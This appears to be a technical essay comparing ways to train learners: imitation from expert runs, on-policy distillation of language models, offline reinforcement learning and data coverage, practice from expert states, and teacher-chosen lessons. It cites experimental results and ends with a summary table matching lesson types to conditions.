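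But the search model could try many combinations in one long text and got credit if any was right, while the solution-only model had one try. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) removed this advantage by letting the solution-only model write as many separate answers as it could with the computing power the search model used, and counting a success if any was correct. The solution-only model could write many answers, because each token takes more computing power as a text gets longer.

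The solution-only model did better on Countdown than the search model at every level of computing power. It solved most problems within ten attempts and found shortcuts that the search program lacked. The search model mostly reproduced the program's order of search, including its inefficient parts. Training the search model on a mixture of 32 search methods helped, but not enough to overtake the solution-only model. Leaving out one intermediate step of each search helped more, bringing the two models roughly level, perhaps because the search model could work out that step without writing it down.

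On hard Sudoku puzzles, however, the search model did better. A Sudoku puzzle has about 60 cells to fill, so separate attempts are less likely to succeed. If a model got each cell right 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it would complete fewer than 1 puzzle in 20. With the same accuracy per step, it would solve 86 per cent of Countdown problems, which take three steps. The search examples were also better for Sudoku, where the program that wrote them solved 98 per cent of the puzzles, compared with 57 per cent of the Countdown problems. Qin and colleagues' experiment doesn't separate these two explanations.

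Qin and colleagues then trained the models with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers. The search model improved at every level of computing power and found search strategies that weren't in its examples. The solution-only model got better at answering on the first try, but its repeated attempts became less useful. Examples with mistakes may therefore be more useful as a starting point for reinforcement learning than as something to copy exactly.

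### Grading the learner's own answers

The mistakes in these searches are a program's, and the learner may make different ones. On-policy distillation instead uses text that the learner, or student, writes itself. Like DAgger, it has a teacher comment on the states that the student reaches. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) describes this procedure:

```
1. The student writes an answer.
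2. For each token in it, calculate how likely the teacher
   would have been to write that token after the same text.
3. Reward the student for tokens the teacher finds likelier
   than the student does, and penalise the others.
4. Update the student, and repeat with new answers.
```

The reward for a token is

r = log P(token | text so far, teacher) − log P(token | text so far, student)

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.8 and the teacher gives it 0.1, the reward is log(0.1/0.8), or about −2.1. In an example from Thinking Machines, a question asks how many ice cubes remain in a hot frying pan. The student treats it as plain arithmetic and gets the wrong answer. The teacher's probabilities penalise the phrases that led to the mistake, but not the final answer, which follows from them. Each reward concerns only one token, so it doesn't reflect whether that token makes later steps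 easier. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) calls this myopic.

Thinking Machines compares on-policy distillation to learning chess with a coach who grades each move the learner makes. It compares reinforcement learning to playing without a coach and finding out only who won, and copying a teacher's text to watching a grandmaster.

The best-known results come from Qwen3, a family of open models. After training on teacher-written text, a Qwen3 model scored 55.0 per cent on AIME 2024, a maths competition. Reinforcement learning raised this to 67.6 per cent using 17,920 hours of processor time, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4 per cent using 1,800 hours. The student writes its own answers under both methods, so this comparison is weak evidence about which states to show a student. It is mainly evidence that a more detailed training signal helps, although the distilled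 student also had the help of a stronger model.

Thinking Machines' own experiment changed both the states the student trained on and the training signal. The student scored 60 per cent after training on 400,000 teacher-written solutions, and 70 per cent after further training with on-policy distillation on about 77,000 questions. Thinking Machines estimates by extrapolation that reaching 70 per cent by copying alone would have taken about 2 million teacher-written solutions.

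In another test, a student wrote 5,120 answers to a single maths question and came close to its teacher's score on the competition. A student's repeated attempts at one question can lead to many different states, whereas a second expert run from the same start on the cliff board added nothing new. The teacher was the same model after reinforcement learning, though, so the student probably had most of the necessary skills already.

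### States or signal?

*Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (Zhao, Xin and colleagues, 2026) varied the states and the signal separately. Either the teacher or the student wrote the text, and training then compared their probabilities for each next token using forward or reverse KL. Forward KL penalises the student for giving low probability to tokens that are likely under the teacher. Reverse KL, which the reward above uses, penalises it for giving high probability to tokens that are unlikely under the teacher. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over four maths tests and two teachers, after training on the first 128 tokens of each text or on up to 4,096.

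| Who wrote the text | Signal | Up to 128 tokens | Up to 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Forward KL | 30.7 | 31.7 |
| Teacher | Reverse KL | 32.8 | 33.4 |
| Student | Forward KL | 29.2 | 35.8 |
| Student | Reverse KL | 34.5 | 36.5 |

With short texts, who wrote them made almost no difference on average, and the training signal mattered more. With long texts, using the student's own writing added about 3.6 points and reverse KL only 1.2, as we would expect if errors compound.

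Training with reverse KL on long texts that the student wrote also made the average answer run almost to the limit of 8,192 tokens. One such model scored about 45 per cent on a maths test, then fell to 36 per cent during reinforcement learning. Its counterpart trained with forward KL started lower, at about 40 per cent, but was better prepared for reinforcement learning and rose to about 45 per cent.

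Teacher-written text has a practical advantage because developers can store and reuse it. In one comparison with short texts, training on it produced a similar score to training on the student's text, with much less computing power. The student's text gave better results for the same number of training steps, but not necessarily for the same amount of computing power.

### When the teacher gets lost

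A language model acting as teacher may be less reliable than usual when it continues text that only a student would write, because it learned from other texts. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, tested this by having a teacher finish answers that a student had begun. When the teacher took over after 1,000 tokens, its success rate was 37 percentage points higher than the student's, but after 16,000 tokens it was only 2 points higher. The test used only answers longer than 16,000 tokens, and the student may already have been struggling in many of them.

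*O²PD* (2026) found the same pattern with a student that solved 73.8 per cent of a set of maths problems and a teacher that solved 85.8 per cent. The teacher did worse at finishing an answer the more of it the student had written, and the student did better the more of it the teacher had written.

This can make the teacher's states the better choice even when the student's own actions need grading. In *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay*, Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained students that solve problems in several steps with tools such as Python or a search engine. In ordinary on-policy distillation, the student produces all the steps before the one being graded. Their method instead replays the teacher's recorded steps up to some point, lets the student write the next one, and has the teacher grade it. The table shows average scores in per cent, and the numbers in the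 model names give each model's size in billions of parameters.

| Task | Teacher | Student | Student's own earlier steps | Teacher's earlier steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 4B | 4B | 55.1 | 57.2 |
| Maths | 8B | 4B | 51.0 | 53.7 |
| Maths | 30B | 4B | 51.1 | 52.5 |
| Maths | 30B | 8B | 56.5 | 56.8 |
| Search | 4B | 4B | 40.6 | 40.5 |
| Search | 8B | 4B | 39.1 | 39.0 |

Training on the teacher's steps gave better results in maths and equal results in search. Liao and colleagues argue that the teacher stays reliable on the student's searches but not on the student's maths. But their method also trains the student on early steps more often than late ones, while ordinary on-policy distillation gives all steps equal weight. They found that favouring early steps improved results, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the teacher's states. When they trained one student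 on both tasks, the advantage in maths disappeared (55.3 against 55.4 per cent).

Copying the teacher did not work as well. A 4B student that only copied the 4B teacher's maths runs scored 46.1 per cent, up from 45.0 per cent before that training. When it instead trained by writing its own next step after the teacher's earlier steps, with the teacher grading it, it scored 57.2 per cent.

In a further test, Liao and colleagues kept the 8B teacher as the grader but took the earlier steps from other models. Steps from larger or stronger models made the student worse. Those models performed better, but this teacher gave less useful advice in the states they produced.

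A higher-scoring teacher can fail as a grader too. Li and colleagues compared two teachers for a 1.5B student. One was the same model after reinforcement learning, and the other was a 7B model with slightly better scores. The student closed more than 80 per cent of the gap to the smaller teacher but learned nothing useful from the larger one. Li and colleagues attribute this to differences in how the models reason and to whether the teacher has learned anything that wasn't in the student's training.

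### Stored answers and a first phase of copying

The student doesn't always have to write new answers during training. *Semi-OPD*, a method in *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026), trains on answers the student wrote earlier. It beat ordinary on-policy distillation in 14 of 17 combinations of teacher and student, by up to 13.6 percentage points, and trained up to 11 times as fast. It also grades tokens after shorter stretches of text, where the teacher is more reliable, so the stored answers alone don't explain its success.

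Old answers go out of date, though more slowly than one might expect. *Teaching a Moving Student* (2026) recorded a student's early answers and checked them again after 40 training steps. By then, 99 per cent of the recorded openings had become less likely under the student. The average KL divergence between the student's and the teacher's next-token probabilities at those openings had fallen from 0.774 to 0.448, so the student still had more to learn from the teacher in states it was becoming less likely to reach.

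Developers can also combine the two approaches by letting the student copy the teacher before it practises on its own answers. Li and colleagues first trained a 1.7B student on 200,000 answers from a 4B teacher. On-policy distillation then worked considerably better than without this phase, and the advantage lasted. Some of the difference probably came from the student having had much more training, but its predictions also started closer to the teacher's, which made the teacher's grades easier to learn from.

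The same first phase can do harm if the teacher is weaker than the student. In *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a 0.5B model trained for a particular task taught larger models without that training. Starting by copying the small model's answers lowered the final score by 6.6 points for a 3B student, 15.7 for a 7B student and 19.4 for a 14B student. Training only on teacher-written answers did worse than on-policy distillation in every combination of models, by anywhere from less than 1 point to 28.4 points. The gap was smallest when teacher and student came from the same base model, and largest when a small teacher taught a much larger student.

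## When is watching the best play enough, and who should choose the states when it is not?

Some researchers think the best play is a good lesson. *The Sample Complexity of Teaching-by-Reinforcement on Q-Learning* argues that a teacher who can demonstrate hardly has to worry about exploration, because "the optimal policy will naturally visit all important states". A teacher who can only give rewards must first steer the learner to each state.

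The paper ranks three ways to acquire a policy by how much experience they take. Learning alone takes the most, learning from a teacher's rewards takes less, and learning from demonstrations takes the least. With demonstrations, the amount needed doesn't grow with the number of actions, because a learner that has seen the right action doesn't have to try the others.

This is a good argument for demonstrating, but not necessarily for demonstrating only the best play from the usual start. The paper's lowest figure, one step per state, is for a teacher that can show any state. On the cliff board, the best policy visits 13 of the 37 states, so the claim is true there only if the other 24 don't matter.

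States the expert never visits are unimportant to a learner that starts where the expert started, rarely leaves the expert's route, and needs only the expert's policy. An exact copier in the standard game meets these conditions, so a single run of 13 steps teaches it everything it will use.

Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022) proved in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* that no method can do much better than cloning in the worst case when the data come from the best policy and the start states stay the same. Their result covers tasks whose total reward is at most 1. For any method, some task has an expected loss at least proportional to SH/N, where S is the number of states, H is the effective length of the task and N is the number of recorded steps. Cloning matches this bound apart from logarithmic factors. Its loss comes from states missing from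 the data, where any method has to guess unless it can generalise from other states.

### One pull or three thousand

The learner's aim can matter more than anything else. In the earlier example with ten slot machines, one pull was enough to teach which machine was best, while teaching every average payout took about 3,000 pulls. The single pull works only if the learner trusts the teacher to pick the best machine. The learner then learns from the teacher's choice, even if that pull pays nothing.

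The 3,000 comes from Hoeffding's inequality. Each average must be accurate to within 0.1, and splitting the 5 per cent risk of error equally leaves 0.5 per cent for each machine, so one machine needs

ln(2/0.005) / (2 × 0.1²) = ln(400) / 0.02 ≈ 300

pulls. Walsh and Goschin give the general formula, k/(2ε²) · ln(2k/δ) for k machines, error ε and total risk δ. Of the 3,000 pulls, about 2,700 are on machines that an expert playing for money would never touch.

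Without trust, even the simpler aim takes many pulls. Suppose the best machine pays 0.6 on average and the others pay 0.5. A learner that checks for itself which is best needs estimates accurate to within 0.05. By the same formula, that takes four times as many pulls, or about 12,000 in all. A method that dropped the poor machines sooner would need fewer, but still more than one.

The single pull also stops being useful if the payouts change. *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs* (2026) gives an example with three machines. An expert always pulls machine 3, which is the best until the payouts change and machine 1 becomes the best. The expert's record contains nothing about machines 1 and 2, so the learner has to explore for itself. The learner's regret over K further pulls grows in proportion to √K, however long the record is. A record that covered all three machines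 could have helped in some cases.

### What stored data has to cover

Many learners can't explore and must find a good policy from a fixed record of states, actions and rewards. This setting is called offline reinforcement learning, and *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, calls coverage its central challenge. If the record never includes a state that the best policy would visit, no method can reliably learn what to do there.

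*Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (2025) describes two extreme kinds of record. One comes from a nearly optimal policy and suits imitation. The other contains every action equally often, which suits many offline methods because their guarantees depend on coverage. Kumar and colleagues measure coverage with a coefficient that earlier researchers introduced:

C* = the largest value of d*(s, a) / μ(s, a)

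Here d* is the share of the best policy's steps that take action a in state s, and μ is the share of the record with that state and action. On the cliff board, without discounting, each of the expert's 13 moves has a d* of 1/13. If the record contains only expert runs, C* is 1, the lowest possible value. If it covers all 148 combinations of state and action equally, C* is 148/13, or about 11.4. If half the record comes from expert runs and half covers all combinations equally, C* is only about 1.8, and the record includes the 135 combinations missing from the expert runs.

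By this measure, pure expert data is ideal, because C* considers only what the best policy does. But the two kinds of learner react very differently when C* rises. Leaving out constants and logarithms, Kumar and colleagues' limits on the expected loss are

```
cloning:       (C* − 1) · H/2  +  S·H/N
offline RL:    √(C* · S·H/N)   +  C* · S·H/N
```

The offline method here is conservative, meaning it lowers its estimates for actions that rarely appear in the data. Suppose H is 100 and SH/N is 0.01. When C* is 1, the limit is 0.01 for cloning and 0.11 for the offline method. When C* is 1.8, the limit for the offline method is about 0.15, but the limit for cloning is 40, which guarantees nothing when the total reward is at most 1. The cloner copies bad actions along with good ones, while the offline learner can use the recorded rewards to tell them apart.

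Offline learning can tolerate noise, and a further condition in Kumar and colleagues' proof shows why noise can help. Every move that makes up at least b/H of the best policy's steps must make up at least b of the record. If H is 100 and b is 0.01, a move that the best policy makes once in 10,000 steps must appear at least once in 100 steps of the record. An expert's own runs usually won't satisfy this, because the record must show some of the expert's rare moves a hundred times as often as the expert makes them.

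Under this condition, they report that the loss grows with √H instead of H, so noisy data has the advantage in long tasks. Their choice of b illustrates this poorly, because it gives a limit on the loss above 1, which again guarantees nothing. But with 10,000 states, a million recorded steps, H at 100, b at 0.01 and C* at 2, their formula gives a limit of about 0.23 for noisy data, compared with 1 for cloning expert data.

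The experiments are more convincing. Kumar and colleagues trained simulated robots on equal amounts of expert data and noisy data, which included failed attempts. The table shows success rates averaged over three training runs.

| Task | Cloning, expert data | Offline RL, expert data | Offline RL, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open and grasp | 33.2% | 51.9% | 92.4% |
| Close, open and grasp | 17.4% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
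| Pick, place, open and grasp | 14.5% | 23.5% | 85.7% |

The last two columns use the same kind of learner, so most of the improvement seems to come from the data. But the learner also used rewards, which cloning ignores, and it needed careful tuning. Without tuning, it did worse than cloning on two of the three tasks with expert data.

Varying where expert runs start can also help. In a maze with a simulated four-legged robot, more varied starts raised the offline learner's success rate from 55.9 to 67.0 per cent, but the cloner's only from 53.2 to 55.2. Results differed so much between training runs that even the larger gain is uncertain.

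Random data can work well in other tasks too. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) trained an offline learner to schedule jobs on machines and found that it did better when trained on records of random schedules than on records of schedules made by sensible rules. Adding random choices to the rule-based schedules improved coverage and narrowed the gap. The datasets differed in other ways, including size, so coverage may not be the only cause.

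Even perfect coverage in this sense can fall short. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) studies tasks with continuous states and actions, such as a robot's joint angles and the forces on them. Expert data has the best possible coverage by the usual measures, but a copier's errors can still grow exponentially with the length of the task. An error that grows by 10 per cent per step is almost 14,000 times as large after 100 steps. Earlier work had proved that in some of these tasks, no method that learns only from ordinary expert runs can avoid this problem.

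Zhang and colleagues proved that random noise can prevent this when it is added to the controls in some of the expert's runs, much as in DART. The noise works because it pushes the system in the directions where errors would otherwise grow. The expert must be able to recover from small disturbances, but doesn't have to watch the learner or label its states. In a simulated running task, enough noise worked about as well as methods that consult the expert repeatedly.

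They also identify a case where ordinary expert runs are enough. Some systems settle by themselves after a disturbance, including many robots with a built-in controller that holds the arm at a target position. In these systems, the learner can choose several actions at once and carry them out before looking at the state again. Its errors then have fewer chances to affect its next decision, and they fade instead of growing.

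### Good places to practise

An expert's run may be a poor thing to copy but still show a learner where to practise. On the cliff board, all eleven moves that lead over the edge start from cells on the expert's route, although the expert makes none of them. If a learner starts four times in each of the route's 13 cells, trying a different action each time, it sees all eleven falls in 52 steps.

In *Accelerated Online Reinforcement Learning using Auxiliary Start State Distributions*, Mehra, Capone and Schneider (2025) tested this idea in a simulated maze with two large areas connected by a narrow bridge over lava. The learner gets a reward only when it reaches the goal or falls into the lava, and ordinary trial and error rarely gets it across the bridge. The researchers used 150 states from expert runs, about as many as one run contains, as starting points for practice, and the learner didn't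 need to know the expert's actions.

At first the program picks all these states equally often. It then favours those from which the learner's attempts end quickly, using the weight

(H − L) / H

where L is the length of the latest attempt and H is the maximum length, here 500 steps. An attempt that ends after 50 steps gives its starting state a weight of 0.9, and one that lasts 450 steps gives a weight of 0.1. Every state keeps a small minimum weight, so the learner can return to places it has forgotten how to handle.

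The learner mastered the maze faster than with any rival method and coped better with unfamiliar starts. Behaviour cloning failed even with 7,500 expert steps. Choosing the expert's states at random was much slower, as was favouring those near the goal, so starting from expert states isn't enough by itself. But the test used a single maze with one dangerous bridge, which suits a method that looks for danger, so other tasks may benefit less.

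A real robot can't restart halfway through a movement with its joints already at the right speed. Duan, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling*, use the expert's states as goals instead, so the learner has to reach them by itself:

```
1. Put the robot in the starting position of one demonstration.
2. Find the furthest state in that demonstration that the robot
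   has already reached often enough, for example 100 times.
3. Pick a goal near that state, up to about 10 per cent of the
   demonstration's length before or after it.
4. Let the robot try to reach the goal with its own policy.
5. For the rest of the attempt, let a behaviour cloner trained
   on the demonstrations control the robot.
```

These attempts train a world model for the robot's policy to practise in. For new situations, another network predicts what the finished task should look like, and the policy uses that prediction as its goal. Duan and colleagues used only 10 to 20 demonstrations per task. The table compares their method with two others that also use a world model. One always aims for the final state of a demonstration, and the other picks goals that should lead to useful exploration.

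| Task | Goals matched to ability | Final goal only | Goals for exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a bottle with a stick | 99% | 68% | 76% |
| Take a nut off a peg | 80% | 2% | 4% |
| Turn a pen in the hand | 82% | 52% | 54% |

The other two methods also lacked the behaviour cloner, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the goals. Duan and colleagues also tested two versions that kept the cloner and changed only the goals, either always using the final state or moving the goals forward on a fixed schedule. Both did clearly worse, often because the robot ended up far from anything in the demonstrations before the cloner took over.

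Removing the cloner also slowed learning, even though standard imitation methods generally did badly on these tasks. (One of them did best at placing an object on a shelf.) A copy too weak to finish a task can apparently still guide a learner toward useful things to try.

### Teacher, learner or chance?

In principle, a knowledgeable teacher has an advantage in choosing the states. Suppose the lamp that comes on at one setting and stays on at all higher ones now has 1,023 settings and comes on at setting 500.

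- A teacher needs two examples: off at 499 and on at 500.
- A learner that chooses its own tests can start in the middle and halve the range each time, which takes 10 tests.
- If chance picks the settings, it takes an average of about 1,500 examples before both 499 and 500 have come up.

Cakmak and Thomaz (2010), in *Optimality of Human Teachers for Robot Learners*, cite a general result from the theory of teaching that a learner choosing its own examples can never learn faster than one with an optimal teacher. A teacher that knows the answer can work out which examples the learner would choose and show exactly those, so the best lesson is never longer than the learner's own sequence. It can be much shorter, because the learner has to search for the boundary that the teacher already knows.

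People often fall well short of this ideal. Cakmak and Thomaz asked 24 people to teach a robot what a "house" is, using pairs of coloured paper shapes. A house was a pink triangle on top of a square, whatever the size of either shape or the colour of the square. The best lesson takes five examples. The first house leaves 64 possible rules. A second house that differs from the first in every irrelevant way leaves 8. Three near misses, each wrong in one relevant way, then reduce the number to 4, 2 and finally 1.

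Most people stopped while more than one rule was still possible, and those who narrowed it down to one used about twice as many examples as necessary. Only 2 of the 24 changed all the irrelevant features at once, and only about a third of the near misses were as informative as they could be. In a second experiment, people taught much faster when the researchers explained the strategy to them. A learner that asks good questions may therefore do better than one with an untrained teacher, even though teaching is better in theory.

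A teacher with limited time also has to decide when to step in. Amir, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training*, studied this in the game Pac-Man, with a trained program as the teacher and a fixed budget of advice. They used a measure of how important a state is that Torrey and Taylor had proposed in 2013:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) is the teacher's estimate of the total future reward after taking action a in state s, so I(s) is the gap between the values of the best and worst actions. On the cliff board, the gap above the fifth cliff cell is 106 points (−7 against −113). In the top two rows, the gap is never more than 2. A teacher who can give advice only a few times should therefore give it along the edge.

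The most successful teacher advised only when the gap was above 200 points and the learner was about to choose a different action. After 200 training games, its learner scored an average of 3,056 points, compared with 2,688 for the next best method. Other learners asked for advice when they thought a state was important, when they were unsure what to do, or when a state looked unfamiliar. They all did better than a learner without advice. But they did about as well as learners whose teacher used up its budget at the start, so a teacher had to choose states well to improve on the learners' own choices.

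This teacher had to watch the learner for about 90 games before using up its budget, while a teacher that corrected every mistake from the start used up its budget in 10. Amir and colleagues therefore had the learner ask for attention and the teacher decide whether to give advice in that state. This took less of the teacher's attention and worked about as well as having the teacher watch all the time.

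Asking for advice when uncertain can also help a learner avoid the harm that general rules do. *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gave a learner in a simple game the rule "go up whenever you are on a ladder", and it learned less well than without the rule. In a block-stacking task, a learner that asked an expert when it was uncertain did better than one without advice. Because the tasks were different, these results don't directly show that asking is better than following a fixed rule.

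Choosing states at random is the simplest method, because it requires no knowledge of the learner or the task. It works best when useful states are common or close to the expert's route, as with the noise that Zhang and colleagues added to robot controls, and badly when useful states are rare, as in the lamp example. Epstein's experiments showed that a trainer's random errors can also make its lessons worse.

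### What does choosing cost?

To choose states well, a teacher needs to know what the learner lacks. In *Know Thy Student* (Wang, Wu and Goodman, 2022), a teacher demonstrates routes through small grids to a learner that may already know some of them. The teacher first tests the learner five times, each time naming a state and seeing whether the learner would take the right action there. It then demonstrates from states where the learner is probably wrong.

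These lessons worked better than demonstrations from random states and repeated less of what the learner already knew. Surprisingly, testing the learner in random states was about as good as choosing the tests carefully, and sometimes better. Wang and colleagues suspect that their measure, whether the learner's action matches the teacher's, is a poor way to decide where to test next. A teacher also has to keep its model of the learner up to date, as the adaptive reward teachers showed.

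The learner needed far fewer steps with this teacher than alone. But the comparison doesn't count the teacher's own training, which took 5,000 episodes of up to 100 steps each, or up to 500,000 steps in total. Such a teacher makes sense if it already exists or will teach many learners, but training one for a single learner could take more work than it saves.

Even an expensive teacher may be unable to do the task. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When and What to Teach*, used GPT-4o to teach a small language model to carry out tasks on web pages. GPT-4o succeeded on only 84 of 125 tasks in one test. When the small model fails, their system looks up how the teacher did on similar tasks. It asks for a demonstration only if the teacher usually succeeded or if there are too few similar tasks to judge by.

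The system then trains on only part of each run. It keeps the steps in the teacher's successful run to which the small model assigns the lowest probability, and the mistakes in the small model's failed run that it is most likely to repeat. This reduced calls to the teacher by 22.6 per cent on average and training compute by 52.1 per cent across two sets of tasks.

Zhang and colleagues describe the success rates as comparable. In the test with 125 tasks, the average number of successes rose from 37.5 to 40.5 with one training method but fell from 44.5 to 40.5 with another. These averages come from few runs, so both changes may be partly due to chance, but the savings may also come with some loss of success.

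Reaching the chosen states can take more work than choosing them. Mehra and colleagues' method needs a simulator that can start from any state. Duan and colleagues' method only has to recreate the start of a demonstration, and not always exactly. For example, if the task is to put a peg in a hole, the peg can start in a different place than in the demonstration, but the hole has to be in the same place because the robot can't move it.

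Safety can rule out the most informative states. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a company that can't put an unsafe self-driving car on the road just to collect better data, so it has to learn from records of human driving. Mehra and colleagues' method deliberately starts the learner where it is most likely to fail, which is sensible in a simulator but unacceptable in the real world when failure is dangerous. In such cases, a careful expert's ordinary runs may be the only real data available, and examples of failure have to come from simulation.

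The table brings these conditions together. "Any" means that the condition makes little difference to the choice.

| Learner's aim | Start states | Learner's errors | Access to reward | What the teacher knows and controls | Suitable lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy one policy | Same as the expert's | Rare or easy to repair | Not needed | Can do the task well | Ordinary runs of the best play |
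| Copy one policy | More varied than the expert's | Rare | Not needed | Can set the starts | Best play from chosen starts |
| Copy one policy | Any | Frequent or growing | Not needed | Can recover from errors, and can add noise or correct the learner | Corrections near the expert's route or in states the learner reaches |
| Find the best of several known options | Same | Any | Not needed if it trusts the teacher | Knows the best option | One demonstration of it |
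| Learn all payouts or how the world works | Any | Any | Needed for payouts | Can choose actions, and ideally states | Tests of everything still unknown |
| Infer a goal for use elsewhere | Any | Any | Hidden from the learner | Knows the reward, and can choose starts or maps | Best play where the alternatives are tempting |
| Improve on stored data | May differ from those in the data | Any | Recorded with each step | Can record noisy runs safely | Expert runs mixed with noisy ones |
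| Improve by practice | Can restart or travel to expert states | Frequent but safe | Available during practice | Has a few expert runs and can track progress | Practice in expert states at the edge of its ability |
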